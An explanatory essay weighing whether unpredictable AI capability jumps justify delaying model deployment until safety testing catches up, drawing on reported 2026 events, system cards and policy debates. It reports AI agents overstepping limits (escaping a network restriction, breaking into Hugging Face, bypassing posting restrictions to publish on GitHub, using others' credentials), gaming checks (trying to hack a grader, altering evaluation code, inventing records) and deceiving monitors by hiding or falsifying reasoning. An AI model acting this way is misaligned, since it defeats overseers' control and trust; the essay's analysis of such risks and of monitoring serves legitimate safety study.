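# Whether unpredictable jumps in AI capability justify delaying deployment until safety testing catches up

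## What a capability jump, a deferral and a safety test are

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to offer users in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

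A deferral is a developer's decision to postpone a stage of deployment until it has finished stated safety tests and the model has passed them. A model can fail tests that the developer has finished. OpenAI ran its tests and got a bad result, which, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, was about how the model behaved and not simply its greater power. A capability jump is a gain that is larger or earlier than past trends or stated forecasts implied. The decision to defer is harder when a jump lets a model do things nobody forecast and nobody has yet built a test that could show whether releasing it is safe. The question is whether such a jump gives the developer good reason to wait until testing has caught up, when waiting also postpones whatever good the model would have done.

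The question predates the current models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that generated passable prose, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It published larger versions in stages and the full one in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, circulated an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. The laboratories kept training. Beginning with Anthropic in September 2023, the leading ones adopted company frameworks built on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. By 2026 some developers were delaying in earnest. Besides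 shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models that September. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* described a wider push in the industry at the time to slow down until safety measures catch up.

OpenAI delayed a release in 2019, whereas the signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted to delay training. Delaying one stage may do little to reduce the risks that arise at another.

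### The stages of a model's life

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. They adjust its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that make up the model, to reduce its errors. The pretrained model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. To make it usable, developers train it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks.

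A developer can stop either process at any point and keep or discard the result. Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* that OpenAI chose to keep the model in September and planned more reinforcement learning on its base. The shelved model therefore remained in development inside the company. A model can also reach outside systems during training. On 20 September an OpenAI agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, got past a network restriction during a training run and reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

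In the next stage, internal deployment, the company uses the model itself, often to build later models. Outsiders see little of this stage, and the models used internally can be well ahead of those on sale. When METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff into Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, they learned of three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be unassisted, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That number comes from informal polls and interviews, and people judge their own speed badly, but the gap between internal and public models is real, since no customer could use the models doing this work.

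A company can end internal deployment by switching the model off, but it cannot so easily undo the work the model has already done. OpenAI warns that a model doing research could alter evaluation code or results, and that these changes could compromise the safety measures of future models if reviewers missed them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces this warning in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that before the company widened internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it checked the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments more strictly and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can halt them.

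In a limited release, a developer gives access to chosen outsiders. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 predecessor of the shelved model, first to organisations in an access programme and then to paying customers and software developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even after general release, OpenAI planned to keep the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a smaller group of testers. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for Claude Mythos, which has looser ones. A developer can therefore run limited and general releases at the same time, deferring certain abilities while it ships the rest.

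Up to this point the company still holds the weights on its own machines, so it can close accounts, tighten a filter or withdraw the model from everyone within hours. It cannot undo harm already done or take back what others have learned from the model. A customer who has learned of a software flaw keeps that knowledge, and a rival can train its own model on the released model's outputs, a practice called distillation.

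A company that openly releases a model's weights gives up its remaining control over the model, because anyone can download the weights, copy them and train them further. David Janků reports in *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, that this further training can remove the safeguards for as little as 200 dollars. Weights can also become public by accident. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within days copies were circulating online. Janků concludes that governments should intervene before development, since a dangerous model that a company declines to release still exists and can be stolen. Even readers who reject that conclusion can accept that deferring release protects the public only as well as the company protects the weights.

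### Three meanings of a jump

People who say that AI has "jumped" may mean that a measured trend has broken, that a steady trend has reached a level with consequences, or that a result has surprised forecasters. People who disagree about deferral often mean different things by "jump."

The best current candidate for a break in the capability trend comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to figures quoted in The Indian Express. The estimate is less firm than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it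 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis and drops to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

METR's time horizons show another break. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the growth rate at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The doubling time therefore fell from roughly seven and a half months to three and a half. The post also forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, so a break need not last.

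If capabilities start improving faster than the earlier trend, a company that scheduled its next dangerous-capability tests by that trend will run them after its model has already crossed the next threshold. The appropriate response is to revise the forecast and test more often, whether or not the model currently awaiting release is dangerous. Deferring that one release does not change how fast capabilities improve.

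Models can also reach an important level of capability through steady improvement. If time horizons double every seven months, a model that manages one-hour tasks today will have successors that manage eight-hour tasks in 21 months, and at some point along that curve people can hand over a day's work unattended. This is not a capability jump, since the trend implied it, though it may feel like one to an employer or a security team. GPT-6.2 Astra is a real example, or close to one. OpenAI classed it as its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to contribute to building better AI. Yet on OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index, thezvi found it hard to tell whether the model was above the trend at all.

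Such a crossing is foreseeable, so a developer can write the tests and build the safeguards before the model exists. If it then has to defer release because the tests are missing, the developer planned badly. Telling when the model has crossed the threshold is harder. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer and an outside evaluator can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed an agreed threshold, even when they have much the same data.

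Whether a capability jump is a surprise depends on who was forecasting. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk and publishes forecasts, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi was not surprised because he had already made large revisions to his expectations. He adds that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the rate of progress has hardly changed, apart from one step up with Claude Mythos. On that reading, part of the surprise came from models that most forecasters could not see.

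A missed forecast is stronger evidence about the forecasters than about the model. But if people misjudged an ability they were measuring, they may also have misjudged abilities they weren't measuring, so it is sensible to test a wider range of the model's abilities before more people get access. The argument for deferral is strongest here, because this testing takes time and nobody can have done it in advance.

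### What safety tests measure

Developers publish their test results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate parts on the model's alignment, meaning whether it tends to act as people intend; its robustness, meaning whether its safeguards hold against users who try to trick it; and its dangerous capabilities.

Capability tests check whether a model can do tasks that would matter if it were helping a criminal or a hostile state. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, and the model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reported. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges stayed unsolved. Such failures show where a model's ability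 ends. If a model solves everything, testers know only that its ability is at least that great. Capability testing has therefore caught up when the model still fails the hardest tasks and testers have tried hard enough to make it succeed that the failure is believable. This effort, called elicitation, includes better prompts, more tools, extra computing and further training. Testers could always do more of it, and a later user with better tools may get more out of the same model.

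No one can run a decisive test for some dangers. One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when a model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of this threshold, but its *System Card* (2026) acknowledges some uncertainty about that judgement. Testing for such a danger is finished when the company has enough indirect evidence to decide.

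Behaviour tests check whether a model oversteps its permissions, cheats on a task or misreports its work when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. GPT-6.1 Astra failed in this area. The best such tests imitate ordinary use. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its Sol model. Even a sample that large can miss rare failures. If the run had shown no failures at all, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) would have ruled out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a million tasks would still produce about 55 failures.

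The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in deployment. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did, so a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Behavioural testing would have caught up when test conditions are realistic and numerous enough that such misbehaviour no longer surprises developers, a standard no developer has claimed to meet.

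In safeguard tests, people or programs act as attackers and try to talk the model out of its refusals (a "jailbreak") or get past the filters around it. This testing can be said to have caught up when skilled attackers have spent a stated amount of effort and found nothing serious. Anthropic reported in its system card that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Claude Fable 5.1. A company that is unsure of its safeguards can also set them too strictly instead of waiting. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1, accepting that its filters would block some harmless requests while it worked to make them more accurate. OpenAI saw GPT-6.2 Astra resist jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and adjusted the model's limits on what it refuses before releasing it.

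Which safety tests matter most depends on the next stage of release. Before internal deployment, tests of behaviour matter most, since the users are mostly the company's own staff and the main worry is what the model does unprompted. Tests of the safeguards matter more before general release, because any attacker with an account can then try to get past them. Before a release of open weights, almost only the capability tests matter, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards and retrain its behaviour.

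## The case for waiting until testing is complete

The people who would have a developer wait after a capability jump argue roughly as follows:

1. Recent AI systems have surprised the people who built them.
2. A system that surprises its makers may have dangerous abilities or tendencies that existing tests do not cover.
3. Nobody can undo some of the harm that such a system could do.
4. Waiting postpones most of the benefits of a release and destroys few of them.

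They conclude that a developer should not cut its evaluation short to deliver the benefits sooner.

The argument depends most on the claim about irreversible harm. If every harm were reversible, a developer could release a surprising model, monitor its use and correct mistakes as they appeared. It might well learn more from a month of real use than from a month of testing, and a surprise would justify little more than close monitoring. The claim about postponed benefits is the easiest of the four to dispute, but it matters almost as much because the argument weighs a loss that people can make up later against one that they can't.

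### Surprise and untested hazards

Much of the evidence that AI systems surprise their makers comes from the makers' own staff. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the speed of AI development. One of them, Stephanie Chan, commented that the pace had surprised her "again and again" in recent years, however often she updated her predictions. In November, more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Madison Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many had worked directly with the models.

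In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He fears that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. His other reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI agents undergoing a safety test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them, and some appeared to sacrifice themselves for the success of the group.

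The Hugging Face incident supports the claim about untested hazards, since OpenAI was testing the agents and still did not foresee how they would behave together. It is weaker support for delaying a release, because the harm occurred before any customer had the models and a later release date would not have prevented it.

In late November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy in the coming decades, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. A tester looking for help with weapons or ordinary hacking might never have set such a problem. thezvi's *AI #197* says that anyone who claims that AI will only do the things on some list "is reasoning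 from a bad premise". Because Anthropic had not released the models, cryptographers learned of the weakness before the public had access to the models that found it.

Most surprises will probably turn out to be harmless. The argument requires only that a surprise makes an undiscovered hazard likely enough to justify looking for one. How long to look depends on how bad the hazard could be.

### Irreversible harm and postponed benefits

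Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face break-in hurt no one and did little economic damage. He worries about a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies. Within six to 12 months, he wrote, such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this. Damage on that scale would be terrible, but people could repair much of it. The stronger examples of irreversible harm are an engineered pandemic and a lasting loss of control over AI systems.

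In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues from the risk of losing control of AI. Safety research takes time, he argues, and in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if it slows AI development enough for that research to succeed. Someone who accepts that these scenarios are realistic but opposes any slowdown is in effect saying that, if one happens, "our plan is to die". Carlsmith sets aside readers who think these scenarios are silly, so his argument cannot persuade them without separate evidence that the danger is real.

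The most painful objection to waiting is that even if humanity eventually gets a delayed cure, patients who die in the meantime never will. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this objection in a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses. Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive today and found that even a perfectly coordinated slowdown should last a few years at most, because people would keep dying of other causes during it. Under his assumptions, this holds even if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would at first be almost certain to kill everyone. The result depends on how fast that risk falls with each year of delay. Carlsmith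 replies that leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission, and he expects early safety research to cut the risk fast enough to justify at least a few years of delay. He also admits that waiting does more harm if the world grows more dangerous in the meantime, for instance if weaker AI systems spread the knowledge needed to make biological weapons.

Bostrom and Carlsmith are discussing a slowdown of the whole field. Deferring one model for two months does much less harm, because patients and researchers can still use existing models and lose only what the new one would have added. That loss can still matter. If only the new model could have found a particular drug, the years of clinical trials would start two months later and the cure would arrive two months later. A limited release to medical researchers would reduce the loss. Waiting therefore postpones most benefits, but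 some people lose benefits altogether. Advocates of deferral have to show that it prevents enough harm to justify those losses.

### What the extra time is for

A delay prevents harm only if testers or researchers use it to learn something. Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

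This reasoning suits a capability jump rather well, because researchers need to study the surprising model itself and cannot begin until it exists.

Critics answer that testing may never catch up. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that rapid development and sharply rising computing costs were straining evaluators just as the models' abilities became harder to measure. If a stronger model arrives before the tests for the current one are ready, testers stay behind however long each delay lasts. Longer testing may also reveal less about more capable models. Mills's sources told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully".

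In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose. They say approving models one by one could therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

In reply, Carlsmith objects to requiring a formal proof of safety, or an extremely thorough consensus, before development may continue, because people remain exposed to every other danger while they wait. He would instead have developers meet a new standard at each new level of capability. This standard would be lower, so that developers could meet it, and regulators would revise it as the harms and benefits of further delay change.

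A list of named tests gives the wait an end point, but it cannot include a hazard that nobody has thought of, and such hazards are the reason for waiting after a surprise. A developer could add an open-ended search to the list, with a fixed number of skilled people and weeks. The search would end on schedule whether or not it had found everything, so "complete" testing would mean that the developer had made a stated effort, not that the model was free of unknown dangers.

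### Named tests, a general standard or a ban

Advocates of waiting disagree about what should end the wait. Amodei is among the more moderate. By pacing, he means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so, without a halt to training or technical progress. He proposes to start by placing evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, since it cannot carry out the other steps alone. In a later commentary, thezvi judged that the companies had let evaluators in without giving them the full access they had promised.

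Others would wait for a general standard to be met. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reported that in 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories would lift it only after "broad scientific consensus" that development will proceed safely and controllably, and after strong public support. No particular test result would satisfy those conditions. Scientists could disagree for decades, and a small group of determined doubters might keep the prohibition in place. People who think the danger is extreme may find that acceptable.

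On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Their bill would also temporarily pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules for reviewing models. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a company that broke the rules could be forcibly dissolved and an individual could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders defended the bill by saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not merely ease off the accelerator.

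The sponsors have described the banned systems in two ways. Their summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both also include any system capable of disempowering humanity. The difference matters because today's best models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Large Democratic gains in the November elections have since made some kind of AI safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

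The argument for waiting supports a delay but not a permanent ban, because it assumes that waiting only postpones most benefits. A permanent ban would give up any benefits that only the banned systems could provide. Supporters of a ban must also argue that no amount of testing would make such systems safe. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI came close to this claim in November, when they wrote that something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" even if it were perfectly aligned. Amodei disagrees, believing that developers can build powerful AI safely. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. In reply, thezvi asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. His answer would show whether he objects to the pause itself or only to the chance that rivals would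 ignore it.

### Building the ability to stop

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development. It does not call for an immediate slowdown. Its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. It argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that nobody can predict how much this will speed up progress. Society may then need more time, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

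The least demanding form of the case for waiting is that governments should start building tools such as inspections now. Jumps in capability strengthen this case, because governments that begin negotiating inspections after one jump may still be negotiating when the next arrives. Even someone who thinks every current model is safe can therefore support starting now.

Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". A company that is ahead can slow down alone and use its lead for safety work, but only until its competitors catch up. If a company drops out of the race, the remaining developers still pose the danger. He therefore wants restraints that bind several developers at once. He is fairly hopeful about national regulation, at least compared with international agreements. He argues that if a company's work carries a meaningful risk of killing everyone, the law should require a safety case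 at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, certified by a neutral third party.

Mutual restraint between rivals can last if each believes the other will hold back. Carlsmith illustrates this with an invented example. Suppose a country estimates a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country lowers the risk from 60% to 50% by rushing too, and it also gets to shape the world that follows. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country may then prefer to do whatever the other does. Many people instead assume that rivals will race whatever happens, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does.

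The example shows that inspections and other means of verification would be useful because they give each side reason to believe that the other is holding back. The example also depends on both governments taking the risk seriously. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that dismissed the danger would rush regardless. He also says that an international system for restraining AI could concentrate power in whoever controls it, and that a badly designed one could give authoritarian states an advantage. He wants the ability to stop, but he accepts that these costs could outweigh the benefits of stopping in a particular case, even while serious risks from AI remain.

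### Whether companies that ask for delay gain from it

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman told journalists OpenAI had helped shape its wording. That support has made critics suspicious. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's later proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs that a large company can spread over one family of models, but that they would be unworkable for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

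Amodei has answered that the rules he supports apply entirely or mainly to companies at the frontier. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, disputes this, citing sample legislation that it says Anthropic circulated in Congress. The draft reportedly counts a model as frontier if its training used 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. A threshold as low as the draft's could cover many smaller developers. Hot Air is hostile to Anthropic, but lawmakers can check its claim against the draft.

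Other critics think Anthropic wants too little regulation. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, said the company had backed only one federal bill, which would override certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Bullock and Sacks could both be partly right, because a large company may welcome rules it already meets and oppose rules that would restrict it.

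Self-interest explains some calls for delay better than others. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, which would outlaw a central ambition of their industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September with a warning about AI, denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt". Opponents of regulation can be self-interested too. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reported that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, dismissed the fears as a distraction.

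Outsiders can judge for themselves whether some harms are irreversible and whether patients can wait, so a speaker's motives do not settle those questions. Motives matter more when the evidence concerns unreleased models that only the companies can examine. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) urged readers to take the insiders seriously but admitted that their warnings were "impossible to validate". Outside evaluators with real access could reduce that problem. Until they have it, a company's decision to hold back its own model is more credible than its request that the law hold back everyone's, because the company bears the cost of its own delay and could profit from a rival's.

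## The case for releasing before testing is complete

Most opponents of waiting agree that developers should test their models, but they doubt that finishing the tests before release makes the public safer. Some think a developer learns more by watching a model in use than from another month in the laboratory. Others argue that society adapts better to many small changes than to one large one, that defenders need powerful models before attackers get them, or that rivals will release anyway and the dangers are exaggerated. Each argument must also hold when capability jumps unpredictably, and some are stronger than others in that case.

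### Learning from use

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a model gradually, watches what it does and corrects problems before more people get access. The company restated its support for this approach on 20 July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. It argued that no fixed set of tests "can anticipate every behavior", so a developer must combine testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

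OpenAI's example was a model built to work alone for long periods, which had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that existing tests had not captured. In one task, it was supposed to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

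OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. The sample was small and OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards, but it had discovered these failures only when the model was doing real work, not in its earlier tests.

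Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluator wants. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A developer relying only on the tests might have delayed their release unnecessarily.

These arguments favour learning from use, but OpenAI's main example comes from use inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 came largely from internal evaluations rather than from customers. Supporters of early release can take some comfort from that, but critics can answer that a company whose own staff can find such failures doesn't need to sell the model to learn about them. Still, customers bring tasks that staff would not think of, and OpenAI concedes that its findings from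 internal use may not apply in other settings. The argument therefore supports widening access in steps, but gives little support to starting with a general release.

The case for early release weakens further if the first serious failure would do great harm. Suppose a model unexpectedly causes a disaster once in every 100,000 tasks. A limited release covering 10,000 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while a general release covering ten million tasks would cause about 100 disasters. Deliberate misuse is even harder to learn from, because someone using a model to develop a pathogen would try to look like an ordinary researcher, and the first clear sign might be an outbreak.

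Rolling back may not help either. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but others competing on the same public benchmark had already seen the technique, and six later record entries credit it. That leak was harmless, but a weapon design could spread just as quickly.

OpenAI now accepts much of this. It wrote in December that some failures are too rare to show up in routine use or "too consequential to risk appearing in deployment". It looks for such failures with auditor agents, programs that keep altering a model's tasks and surroundings to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that the agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones.

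OpenAI has made many other changes since July. After the Hugging Face break-in, it disconnected its frontier training environments from the live internet. After the network breach of 20 September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November safety statement. Control Room can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, whereas the September run continued for hours after the alert.

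On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements in November giving four outside organisations access to some of its internal models and systems.

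Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, beginning with evidence that people can still monitor the model. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI still believes in learning from use, but it now wants far more evidence before it widens access, which in practice often means a delay.

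### Smaller steps

Frequent releases may also give everyone else time to adapt. If a company releases a slightly better model every two months, employers, schools and security teams can adjust to each one before the next arrives, instead of facing a year's progress all at once. OpenAI has used a version of this reasoning. It once pictured artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, as arriving in a single jump, but came to see it as a continuous series of systems in which experience with each one helps people prepare for the next.

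Holding models back makes the steps between releases larger. Because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers went straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap was only about two months, so the extra adjustment was probably modest, but repeated deferrals would leave the public increasingly far behind the companies.

thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, replies that there can be important phase changes between one model and the next, after which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. Since AI is improving exponentially, he argues, people who wait for visible harm before they respond will respond too late. He accepts that OpenAI was wrong to withhold GPT-2, but he thinks that anyone who doesn't understand exactly why it was wrong will draw a dangerous lesson from it.

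Releasing in smaller steps also doesn't give people more time to adapt. If a school system needs a year to redesign its exams, six small releases during that year leave it as far behind as one large release at the end. It does get an earlier warning, which is useful. But frequent releases may also make competitors hurry, so that the next steps come sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that being the leading company "also accelerates the field".

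A more basic difficulty is that a capability jump may leave no intermediate model to release. If the ability appeared between one training run and the next, an immediate release delivers the whole jump at once. The developer can still release it in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 by publishing smaller versions first. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, then released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone on 9 June, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), a website hostile to Anthropic. A developer could also begin with strict safeguards and loosen them gradually. Each of these methods holds something back for a while, so anyone who wants society to take small steps has reason to favour partly delaying release after a jump.

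### Defenders before attackers

Delaying a model's release can leave people exposed to cyberattacks. A model that finds unknown flaws in software lets the software's maker fix them before criminals discover them. If criminals get an equally good model first, they can attack every system that still has the flaws. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which advances in AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments and companies to equip defenders before strong offensive abilities become widely available.

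A jump in capability strengthens this argument. When OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, it meant that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Flaws that had been safe because finding them took rare experts months of work would no longer be safe once an attacker had such a model. If its developer delays release to run unrelated tests, defenders lose time they could have used to make repairs.

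The developer can address most of this with a limited release, giving the model to software makers and security firms straight away while it continues to test the safeguards needed for the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos.

However, restricted access can fail. Freedom Bunker reports that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the first day. An access programme also will not reach every defender. Large technology companies are easy to vet, but volunteers maintain much widely used software, and a small hospital may never hear of the programme.

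Finding flaws is also only part of securing software. OpenAI itself points to insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, problems that existed long before these models. Amodei's list of Anthropic's recent precautions includes finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues. A hospital with two technicians could not do the same, however good its model was. Even publishing a fix carries some risk, because attackers can study it and attack systems that don't have it yet.

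Advocates of wider release can fairly object that limiting early access to a short list of organisations protects those that already have the best security. A developer could respond by giving more defenders access and helping smaller ones install fixes, without opening the model to everyone. The defence argument then supports an early limited release followed by a general one, with enough time between them for defenders to act.

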